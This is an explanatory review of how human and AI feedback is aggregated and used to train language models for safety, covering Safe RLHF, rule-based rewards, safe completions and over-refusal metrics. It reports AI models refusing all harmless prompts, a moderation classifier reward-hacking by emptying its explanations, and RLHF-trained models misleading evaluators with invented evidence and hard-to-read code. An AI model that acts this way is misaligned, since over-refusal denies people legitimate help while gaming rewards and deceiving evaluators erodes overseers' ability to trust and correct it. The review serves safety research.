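*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of aggregation rules. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five replies on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and a model without safety training wrote the replies, sometimes under instructions such as answering as someone who believes in patriarchy. There were 1,761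 different replies, each rated by an average of 3.1 people.

Raters gave different scores to the same reply in 85.3% of cases. This figure includes small differences, such as a 4 versus a 5 on the five-point scale.

Ali and colleagues turned the toxicity ratings into five training sets and used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each set. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' replies from 0 to 1. The last column is an estimate from the study's totals.

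| Rule | Change in toxicity | Ratings or labels available |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| One rater's score | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Unanimous cases only | −0.039 | about 260 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a safety signal that voting suppresses. But part of the 53% may come from training on more examples, because the training sets were almost certainly unequal in size. The best-performing rule had about three times as many ratings to learn from as majority vote, and the worst-performing rule had a small fraction of the data. The researchers give no set sizes for this comparison and don't mention matching them, although they did match sizes when comparing demographic groups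 and when comparing DPO with GRPO.

Averaging is the fairer comparison for majority vote, because both produce one label per reply. Averaging reduced toxicity 45% more than majority vote, so the way developers combine ratings seems to matter. The number of usable preference pairs could still differ between the two methods, since two replies with the same label can't form a pair. Keeping every rating did not clearly outperform averaging, which weakens the case that preserving disagreement was what helped.

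This experiment was also a poor test of majority vote. With about three raters and five possible scores, often no score had a majority, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. When there were only two raters and they disagreed, the choice was always random. This probably explains why majority vote barely beat using one person's score. It also means the result is little evidence of how well majority vote would work with ten people answering a yes-or-no question.

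Using a coarser rating scale had a smaller effect. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 after merging it into three points and 0.198 after merging it into two. The two-point version dropped neutral ratings, so it too had less data.

The choice of raters also mattered. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a reply a higher toxicity rating, though the paper describes this as men's ratings being 18% less toxic. With equal amounts of data, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, which is less than half the difference between keeping every rating and using the majority vote.

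The experiment measured toxicity as judged by one AI annotator, which agreed with human experts on 85% of a sample of 50 replies. These results don't show whether the trained models respected minority views, because a rule could lower the toxicity score while completely ignoring some group's objections.

### Acceptable replies that lose

Pairwise comparisons force annotators to choose even when they would accept both replies. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, removed the forced choice in a study of 20 people in Malaysia. For each of 107 prompts, three participants saw replies from three language models and marked each reply as acceptable or not. For example, the question of when Malaysia became independent can be answered with 1957, for the Federation of Malaya, or 1963, for the formation of Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Each date makes sense from a different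 part of the country.

Chua and colleagues define the acceptability of a reply as the share of participants who accept it, A(x, y) = (1/n) Σ u_i(x, y), where u_i is 1 if participant *i* accepts reply y to prompt x. A rule that picks a single winner keeps only the reply with the highest share. On 85 of the 107 prompts, or 79%, two out of three participants also accepted at least one other reply, which the rule would discard.

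Counting only winners also distorted the comparison between positions. The first reply won on 57 prompts, the second on 36 and the third on 14, but they had majority support on 79, 80 and 73 prompts, which is almost even. Many prompts must have had tied replies, so the first position's lead may be partly due to how ties were broken.

Participants accepted most of the replies they saw (625 of 963 ratings, or 65%). If every rating had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, two or more replies would have reached majority support on about 80% of prompts. General leniency would therefore produce a figure close to the observed 79%, so that figure isn't enough by itself to show that the replies reflected distinct cultural outlooks. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for that. The study does establish that annotators often find several replies acceptable when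 they don't have to choose between them.

Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model. An ordinary one would give both replies high scores, but optimising for those scores could still nearly eliminate the runner-up. If one reply has a reward of 1 because all three participants accepted it, and another has 0.67 because two did, optimisation with β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities leaves the second reply with less than 4% of the two replies' combined probability. A better answer to the question about independence would give both dates, but a rule for choosing between single-date replies can't produce that answer unless the model happens to write it.

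### Rewards that discount or drop contested replies

Some recent methods treat disagreement as a sign that a reward is untrustworthy. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small model with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using two AI annotators that rated each reply against a list of criteria. For ratings from 1 to L, their measure of disagreement is

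d = (highest rating − lowest rating) / (L − 1)

If d exceeds a threshold, the method replaces the reply's reward with the average reward of the uncontested replies to the same prompt. The contested reply's reward then equals the group's average, so the reply has no effect on GRPO training. With a threshold of 0.30, a gap of more than 1.2 points on a five-point scale triggers this replacement.

A second mechanism weights each AI annotator by its confidence. The weight is 1/(1 + V), where V is the variance of the rating under the probabilities that the annotator gives to each possible score. An annotator that gives all its probability to a score of 4 has a weight of 1. One that gives equal probability to 1 and 5 has an expected rating of 3, a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.2. The weighted average of these two annotators' ratings is 3.83, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

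On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a plain average of two AI annotators gave a score of 0.307, between the scores each produced alone (0.296 and 0.338). Dropping the roughly 5% of replies with the most disagreement raised the score to 0.347. With a different pair of annotators and both mechanisms together, the score was 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single annotator. On difficult science questions, the best score was 0.412 against 0.406, a difference that Liu and colleagues say isn't statistically significant.

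The results were sensitive to the threshold. In a test on 1,000 of the medical prompts, the score was 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped, 0.330 with 5%, 0.301 with 9% and 0.251 with 14%. It is hard to see why dropping 2% should hurt while dropping 5% helps. A likely explanation is chance differences between training runs, which the published intervals for HealthBench don't account for because they reflect only the choice of test prompts. Liu and colleagues also chose the 5% setting using part of the same benchmark, so its advantage is probably somewhat overstated.

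*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gradually reduces a reward's weight instead of discarding the reward. The method uses two warning signs: variance in annotators' ratings, and disagreement among several copies of the network that estimates future reward. It cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%, but the tests used grid worlds and simulated robots with three artificial annotators, so the figure can't be applied to language models.

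Singha explicitly bases the approach on the assumption that the reward's error is likely to be larger where the annotators or the networks disagree more. This assumption is often doubtful for human safety judgments. All ten annotators missed the accusation in the "start baking at six" post, so a discount based on their disagreement would not have reduced the badly mistaken reward.

### When one annotator sees the harm

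Discounting is well justified when the ratings are close to meaningless, as with the PRISM greeting that one person rated 10, 50 and 100. Ignoring a doubtful high reward can also keep policy optimisation from exploiting a reward model's mistake. Yan and colleagues argue that in long training runs, scoring replies too low does less harm than scoring them too high.

But dropping a case also removes warnings. Suppose GRPO samples four replies to the forum prompt. Two AI annotators both rate the first three 4, 4 and 3. The fourth reply hints that the Orvani are thieves. One annotator misses the hint and gives the reply a 5, while the other notices it and gives the reply a 1.

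With plain averaging, the fourth reply's reward is 3, below the group average of 3.5, so training makes the reply less likely. If developers drop contested replies, its reward becomes 3.67, the average of the other three, and training no longer makes it less likely. The annotator that noticed the harm then has no influence over that reply. Liu and colleagues warn that their filter could exclude cases in which a single judge correctly flags a safety issue.

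Subtracting the spread from the average rating gives a lone objection more weight than a plain average does. Suppose nine human annotators rate the same reply 5 and an Orvani annotator rates it 1. By majority vote, the reply is safe. The average is 4.6, and subtracting half the standard deviation lowers it to 4.0. But the result would be the same if the tenth annotator had misread the scale. And if nine people rated a reply 1 and she alone rated it 5, because it was the only one that described her people fairly, the penalty would lower its reward from 1.4 to 0.8.

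No formula applied to the ratings can distinguish these cases, because they differ only in the raters' reasons. A more sensible use of disagreement is to leave the contested reply out of the current round of training and have people read it along with the lowest rater's reasons. At the 5% rate that Liu and colleagues used for medicine, a run that samples 100,000 replies would produce 5,000 such cases, which would cost at least $5,000 to review at Lambert's price of a dollar or more per judgment. At the 24% rate they used for science, review would cost nearly five times as much, so developers would probably review only the cases in which someone alleged harm.

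The forum vote would also be easier to handle if annotators scored harm and helpfulness separately, as the next section describes. The four people who disliked Reply B's remark about evidence could then give the reply a lower helpfulness score without their votes counting as evidence that Reply A is safe.

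## Updating the model with the reviewed cases

Once developers have chosen how to combine the annotators' judgments, they can use the reviewed cases to retrain the classifier that flags texts, the language model, or both. Retraining the classifier changes which replies the system blocks or sends to reviewers, but not what the language model writes. If reviewers confirm that Reply A breaks the safety policy, a better classifier will catch Reply A after the language model has written it, while a better language model will write Reply B instead.

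The classifier learns from a yes-or-no label on each text, while the language model learns from comparisons or scores of several replies to the same prompt. Updating the classifier can also hide a fault in the language model. If the classifier blocks Reply A, users stop seeing and reporting it, but the language model still writes it as often as before.

### One update, step by step

Suppose reviewers have judged 10,000 cases. Before training, developers set aside, say, 1,000 for testing, and keep related cases in the same set. If a forum post were in the training set and a reworded copy were in the test set, the model could judge the copy correctly just because it had memorized the post.

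Developers add the other 9,000 cases to the older training data. Training on flagged cases alone would distort the reward and could overwrite what the reward model had learned about ordinary requests.

The balance of the new data matters even when it is a tiny part of the training set. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. After policy optimisation, the language model refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Annotators had rated four replies to each prompt, but only a third of the sets for harmless prompts included a low-rated refusal. Good refusals therefore outnumbered bad ones by three to one, and the reward model scored refusals of harmless prompts almost as high as helpful answers. The researchers added a low-rated refusal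 to every set for a harmless prompt and trained again, and the second model no longer refused everything.

After retraining the reward model, developers check how often it ranks the held-out replies as the reviewers did. This check takes far less computing than policy optimisation. Comparing the scores for refusals and helpful answers could have exposed OpenAI's problem early. Developers then optimise the language model against the new reward, with a KL penalty as before.

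The retrained model has to pass several kinds of test. The held-out cases show whether it learned from the reviews. Regression tests repeat cases that an earlier version handled well to check whether the retrained model still does. Red-teaming looks for new harms, and harmless prompts that look dangerous reveal over-refusal. Tests written after training are especially useful because developers can't have tuned the model to pass them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) specifies which of its alignment evaluations were written after training.

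An update that reduces harmful replies often increases wrong refusals. Suppose an update reduces harmful replies from 60 to 20 on a test of 1,000 harmful requests, but raises refusals from 10 to 35 on 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful. If a million real requests include 10,000 harmful ones and 50,000 harmless ones that look harmful, the update prevents 400 harmful replies and causes 1,250 wrong refusals. That may be worthwhile if the harmful replies are instructions for making weapons, but not if they are mild insults.

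If developers accept the trade, they release the model and sample its new replies for review, including some that the classifier didn't flag.

### Why one score for helpfulness and safety fails

The simplest way to train for both helpfulness and safety is to ask annotators which reply is better overall. Let R be a reply's helpfulness and C its harm score, which is positive for unsafe replies and negative for safe ones. Suppose all ten annotators agree that Reply A, a clean summary that repeats the accusation, has R = 2 and C = 1, and that Reply B has R = 1.5 and C = −0.5.

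Six annotators subtract the full harm score from the helpfulness score, so they score A at 1 and B at 2 and vote for B. The other four subtract only a fifth of the harm score, so they score A at 1.8 and B at 1.6 and vote for A. The annotators split 6–4 even though they agree completely about how helpful and how harmful each reply is.

A reward model trained on this vote learns an unknown mixture of the ten annotators' weights, and a new team would change the mixture. The vote also doesn't record whether a reply lost because it was useless or because it was dangerous, and those faults need different corrections.

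In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested separate scores with crowdworkers, who agreed on 61.65% of overall comparisons, 69.00% of those on helpfulness and 66.53% of those on safety. However, separating the questions doesn't guarantee higher agreement. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a related project from the same university, also collected separate comparisons and found agreement of only 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness. Agreement on whether a single answer was safe was much higher, at 81.68%.

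### Safe RLHF

BeaverTails contains the two kinds of label that Safe RLHF needs. More than 70 crowdworkers judged answers to provocative questions and called an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation or self-harm. They then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, always placing safe answers above unsafe ones for harmlessness. The full dataset has 333,963 safety annotations and 361,903 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness.

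Developers train an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a separate cost model on the harmlessness data. If annotators call Reply A unsafe and Reply B safe, the cost model's loss for the pair is

loss = −ln σ(C(A) − C(B)) − ln σ(C(A)) − ln σ(−C(B))

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with the more harmful reply as the winner. The second and third terms compare each reply with an imaginary reply of cost zero, on the border between safe and unsafe, so the cost has a meaningful zero, unlike an ordinary reward. A cost of 1 for Reply A means the model gives it a 73% probability of being unsafe, and a cost of −0.5 for Reply B means the model gives it a 62% probability of being safe.

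Policy optimisation then maximises the expected value of R while keeping the expected value of C below a limit. The method replaces the limit with a penalty, λ (lambda), on each unit of C, and maximises R − λC.

| λ | Reply A: 2 − λ | Reply B: 1.5 + 0.5λ | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | A |
| 0.2 | 1.80 | 1.60 | A |
| 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.67 | tie |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | B |

B wins when 1.5λ is greater than 0.5, so when λ exceeds one third. Developers don't have to guess this value, because training raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a successor for models that also take images, gives the rule

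ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × (average cost − limit)

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose the limit is 0, α is 1, λ is 0.2 and the model writes A and B equally often. The average cost is 0.25, so λ rises to 0.21. It keeps rising until the model writes A less often.

The limit applies to the average, so very safe replies can offset harmful ones. With a limit of 0, the model in the example can still write Reply A a third of the time, because 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−0.5) = 0. Lowering the limit to −0.4 reduces the permitted share to one in fifteen. Dai and colleagues began with a limit on each reply but found it hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with a limit on the average and an adjustable margin.

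Later methods try to strengthen or simplify this limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and substitutes a limit that should hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text. SafeDPO, another successor, does not use reinforcement learning. All of these methods still depend on how well the cost labels capture harm.

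### What the 2023 experiments found

Dai and colleagues ran the whole loop three times on Alpaca-7B, a small model with little safety training. From the second round on, researchers attacked the current model and added the prompts that exposed new weaknesses. The share of replies to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. Its lead of 364 Elo points implies that it would win about 89% of helpfulness comparisons between the two, so it hadn't become safe simply by refusing everything. But the evaluation concentrated on safety-related prompts, and no separate over-refusal rate was reported.

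New prompts also made replies harder for the cost model to classify. Its accuracy in labelling replies as safe or unsafe fell from 95.62% in the first round to 84.54% in the second, when prompts from red-teaming entered the data. In later rounds, λ therefore depended on a cost model that misclassified about one reply in seven.

Dai and colleagues tested whether adjusting λ helped by comparing it with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable one.

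In *BeaverTails*, GPT-4 preferred the Safe RLHF model to Alpaca-7B in 85.57% of comparisons on helpfulness and 82.57% on harmlessness. For a model trained on overall preferences, the figures were 65.07% and 68.64%. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, but the two models also used different training objectives, so the adjustable λ may account for part of it.

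### Written rules in place of comparisons

Even with separate scores, annotators have to judge a great many replies, and developers have to collect new judgments when the safety policy changes. The instructions annotators receive can also be incomplete. In one OpenAI experiment, annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

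Mu and colleagues replaced much of this work with rule-based rewards. Their written policy specifies whether the model should answer a prompt, refuse it briefly, or decline with sympathy, as when someone asks about methods of self-harm. An AI annotator then answers simple yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it apologises or criticises the user. The total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + Σ w_i φ_i

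R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φ_i is the AI annotator's probability that statement *i* is true of the reply, and w_i is the weight of that statement. Suppose the prompt is "Write a letter that will frighten the Orvani into leaving" and the AI annotator is certain of every answer. With made-up weights, the totals might be:

| Reply | R_helpful | Refuses (+1.5) | Insults the user (−1.2) | Contains a threat (−3) | Total |
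|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | 0.5 | yes | no | no | 2.0 |
| Insulting refusal | 0.6 | yes | yes | no | 0.9 |
| The letter | 2.0 | no | no | yes | −1.0 |

Developers have a language model write good and bad replies to each prompt. They then rank these replies by the rules and fit weights that put each reply at least one point above the next worse one. The weights in the table meet this condition. Refusing lowers the reward instead on prompts that the model should answer.

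The method used only 518 human-labelled replies, which researchers needed to improve the AI annotator's instructions. But it required a capable annotator, since average accuracy on the yes-or-no questions was 94% for the largest model and 44% for the smallest.

Researchers on the team then judged replies from three models without knowing which model had written them.

| Safety training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless prompts answered | F1 |
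|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
| Human comparisons | 100.00% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it weights wrong refusals and unsafe replies equally. By that measure, the model trained on human comparisons did worse than the model with no safety training. But it was the safest, so a developer who cared much more about harm than refusals might prefer it. On 790 unsafe prompts from real users, the model without safety training avoided unsafe content 69% of the time, compared with 96% for rule-based rewards and nearly 100% for human comparisons.

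Rules also depend on sorting the prompts correctly. Human labels matched only 85% of the automatic decisions that a prompt should be answered. If a prompt is sorted wrongly, the reward can favour a reply that the policy forbids, even when the AI annotator answers its questions accurately.

### From refusals to safe completions

Rule-based rewards still sort prompts into those to answer and those to refuse, which can go wrong. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show that OpenAI's o3 gave detailed help with igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance when the request looked like a technical exercise, but refused when the user asked for the same information in more suspicious words.

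The researchers therefore judged the reply's content instead of the user's apparent intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed its rules on wrongdoing to ask whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to harm. A general overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable, but practical instructions are not. The reward is

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. A reply can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a safe alternative. With invented scores, a detailed answer to a dangerous question might have h = 1 and s = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets the same reward. A safe overview with h = 0.7 and s = 1 gets 0.7, so training favours it.

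Under R − λC, enough helpfulness can outweigh a serious harm, but here a safety score of zero always makes the reward zero. A reply with a minor violation can still get a higher reward than a safe one. For example, a complete answer with h = 1 and s = 0.8 would beat the fully safe overview.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. In the human evaluation, three to five reviewers judged each pair of replies to 2,000 real prompts about illegal behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

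| Comparison | Replies rated safe | Rated more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Similar models: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| Similar models: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| GPT-5: safe completions | 90% | 56% |
| o3: refusal training | 85% | 32% |

The comparison of similar models is better evidence for the method than the comparison of GPT-5 with o3, because those two models differed in many other ways. It shows a large gain in helpfulness and, at most, a small gain in safety. Safe-completion training also cut by a third the share of replies that reviewers rated clearly unsafe. Reviewers who judge without the policy can find harms that it doesn't cover, but they may not recognise dangerous technical details.

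GPT-5's unsafe replies were usually less serious than o3's. On biology prompts, an AI annotator rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies and 42.7% of o3's. These percentages cover only unsafe replies, so they don't measure how often each model gave dangerous help.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing or hedging on a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Capable models now rarely make such mistakes.

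In a harder case, an Orvani shopkeeper finds a threatening note in a language she can't read and asks for a translation to take to the police. A correct translation has to repeat the threat, so a reward that penalises threatening words will push the model towards refusing to help the person under threat. But someone who wanted to send such a note could tell the same story. Whether a refusal counts as over-refusal depends on whether the safety policy allows translations of threats.

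Even on clearly harmless prompts, the measured over-refusal rate depends on how researchers count partial answers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 962 prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark and 214 safe prompts from XSTest. An AI annotator labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the paper counts both kinds of refusal as failures. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) counts safe partial compliance as a success on one benchmark but partial rejection as a failure on XSTest. If a model answers 80 of 100 harmless prompts fully, answers 12 in part and refuses 8, its over-refusal rate is 8% if partial answers count as successes and 20% if they count as failures.

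The XSTest score in that study also combines two error rates, wrong refusals of harmless prompts (weighted 250/450) and compliance with harmful ones (weighted 200/450). A model can score 10% by wrongly refusing 18% of harmless prompts and never complying with a harmful one, or by never refusing a harmless prompt and complying with 22.5% of harmful ones. Developers need the two rates separately, for the same reason that they need separate rewards.

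A system can also block a request before the language model answers. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) records such blocks separately from the model's own refusals, and counts a refusal only when two AI annotators from different model families agree. It tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found that the older over-refusal tests were close to saturated, which left little room to distinguish between models.

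Refusal rates are also very low in companies' tests of single benign requests. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of benign requests and Claude Opus 4 refused 0.05%, a difference smaller than the margin of error. The rate can be much higher on particular subjects, so these averages don't show how either model would treat the shopkeeper.

### Practice in 2026

Developers now combine trained refusals with other safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes three layers for GPT-6 Astra: the model's refusals, classifiers that monitor the system, and later detection of misuse. On tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

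OpenAI also repeats attacks that worked in earlier testing periods, as in the regression tests described above. It trained Astra to refuse more readily when it considers a user high-risk. Astra can therefore answer a question from one account and refuse the same question from another, so a single over-refusal rate doesn't describe both groups.

Safety updates still involve trade-offs. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. The next month, it reported that Opus 5 responded harmlessly to a high proportion of harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The tests differed, so these results don't show that Opus 5 fixed Sonnet 5's tendency to refuse harmless cyber requests.

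Changing the instructions that the model receives with each conversation can be quicker than retraining it. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, Anthropic largely corrected this by updating those instructions on its own website, and it planned to address the fault in training for later releases. Developers who used the models without these instructions wouldn't get the correction.

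### Reinforcement learning for the classifier

The methods described so far reward a language model for the replies it writes to users. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a language model as a classifier. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this with GRPO on three tasks at Meta. Their classifier reads the content and the policy, writes its reasoning, and gives a verdict.

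When the reward depended mainly on the verdict, the classifier's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became almost meaningless. This is reward hacking, because a correct verdict earned the same reward with or without sound reasoning. Factual errors also appeared to fall, largely because the shorter explanations contained fewer claims.

The researchers then used a reward with four equal parts:

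R_total = 0.25 × (accuracy + format + length + reasoning)

The accuracy reward compares the verdict with the expert label, the format reward checks the layout, and the length reward favours explanations within a target range. The reasoning score comes from an AI annotator or human-written criteria. On one task, adding the length and reasoning rewards raised F1 from 0.47 to 0.60 for one small model and from 0.49 to 0.61 for another, though the 95% intervals overlap slightly in both cases.

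Equal weights create another possible shortcut, because a wrong verdict can score higher than a correct one. If each part is scored from 0 to 1, a correct verdict with good layout but no useful explanation scores 0.5 overall. A wrong verdict with good layout, the right length and a reasoning score of 0.5 scores 0.625. Giving accuracy more weight, or making the other parts depend on a correct verdict, would prevent this.

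Explanations also affect the scores that developers use for flagging. Once the classifier has written its conclusion, it usually gives the final verdict a probability close to 0 or 1, even for a doubtful case. Averaging the scores from several separately written explanations gives more moderate values, though using more than four adds little. This could help developers who select cases near 0.5 for human review.

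Classifiers trained with reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat those trained the ordinary way on tens of thousands. In a further experiment on one task, Liu and colleagues had a model answer each of 677 training examples six times and picked out the 61 on which the model gave inconsistent answers. Training on only those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677.

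The way GRPO compares answers helps explain this. It measures each answer's reward against the group's average, so when the sampled verdicts are all right or all wrong, the accuracy reward doesn't favor any answer over the others. The model can learn from this reward only when the verdicts are mixed. Developers can find such examples without human labels, so they could sample the model's answers first and ask experts to label only the examples with mixed verdicts.

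The result comes from a single task, though, and some of the details are inconsistent. Liu and colleagues say that removing the examples the model always got wrong improved performance, but in their figures F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.86. The published sizes of the easy, hard and mixed groups add up to 703 instead of 677. All the totals would agree if the size of the easy group were 540 instead of the reported 566.

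### Cases that still need people

AI annotators can apply a clear rule to millions of replies, but people have to decide what the rule should be. At Meta, policy makers label the first few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers. Mu and colleagues also assume that the people responsible for the policy have settled it before anyone writes the yes-or-no questions.

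People are most needed when the policy doesn't cover a case or when applying it takes knowledge that the AI annotator lacks. For example, understanding the "start baking at six" post takes local knowledge. For the shopkeeper's translation request, someone has to decide which risk the policy should accept. Conversations about suicide also need expert review, although the three psychiatrists' ratings suggest that one expert's opinion isn't enough.

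People also have to check the AI annotators, especially after a policy change or when a retrained model starts writing unfamiliar kinds of replies. They can't check everything. Liu and colleagues estimate that trained expert reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week. At 300 a week, the 10,000 cases in this section's example would take almost eight months, and the language model might have changed several times by then.

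## Does feedback make a model safe? The argument and its premises

When a retrained model passes its tests, developers know that it behaved well on the cases they tested. To conclude that feedback has made it safe, they need a longer argument with five premises:

1. Harmful cases reach the annotators.
2. The annotators recognise the harm.
3. The reward model extends their judgments correctly to replies that nobody has judged.
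4. A language model optimised for that reward becomes safe and does not merely look safe.
5. The safe behaviour holds in new situations.

Together, the five premises imply that the model is safe by the annotators' standards. If any of them is false, the model may still be safe, but that conclusion no longer follows from the argument.

The first premise is only partly true. The classifier in the earlier example missed a fifth of the harmful replies, though random audits of unflagged text would find some of them.

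### Can annotators recognise the harm?

Expertise doesn't guarantee the second premise, since the three psychiatrists disagreed about harm even after training together. More seriously, policy optimisation changes the replies annotators have to judge. Because the reward comes from human approval, a wrong answer that looks right is rewarded as much as a right one. Training could therefore make a model's mistakes harder to spot.

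In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. They trained the models with PPO. For the story questions they did this twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and once with one trained on general preferences between chatbots. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the problem's two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests of their own.

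Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the stories, 35 people had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run the code. All evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
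|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than random guessing. The trained models quoted the stories selectively or invented evidence, and they wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the checks people usually run.

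A later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, weakens this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model received no story at all, so it had no way to check the answers. Training could therefore reward only plausible arguments, and the language model couldn't learn to answer correctly. When they repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

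They then reran the story task with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

In a further run they kept the other changes but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. Accuracy had earlier fallen as the reward rose, which they took as their sign of reward hacking, but in this run it didn't fall. Something else in the new setup must have removed the decline, which doesn't fit their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking.

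Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models in the other two settings. But they found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The original researchers defended the reward model's limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation, though their paper doesn't mention it.

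The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers try to give both models what they need. It is more relevant to safety cases that nobody involved can check. An annotator without training in chemistry can't tell whether a warning about mixing two cleaning products is accurate, and an outsider can't tell whom the "start baking at six" post accuses. In both cases, annotators may prefer a confident, well-written reply even if it is wrong.

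The best reply to the objection is to give annotators what they lack, such as source documents, more time or an expert to consult. The run with full stories suggests that this can work. Harm is also sometimes easier to recognise than error. For example, anyone can see that a letter telling the Orvani to leave or face the consequences is a threat.

### Does the reward model extend their judgments correctly?

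Even when annotators judge well, the reward model may learn something else from their choices. In *SEAL*, published at the AI conference AAAI, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) audited an open reward model with 435 million parameters. They compared its scores with the human choices in 160,800 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, part of the model's training data. They also scored the pairs with an earlier version of the model that hadn't trained on this dataset, and had GPT-4 label the replies.

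| Earlier version | Audited version | Share of pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sided with humans | Sided with humans | 48% | 86% |
| Sided against them | Sided with humans | 26% | 74% |
| Sided against them | Sided against them | 18% | 34% |
| Sided with humans | Sided against them | 8% | 47% |

The audited model scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of pairs. In 8%, training on the dataset had turned a correct ranking into an incorrect one.

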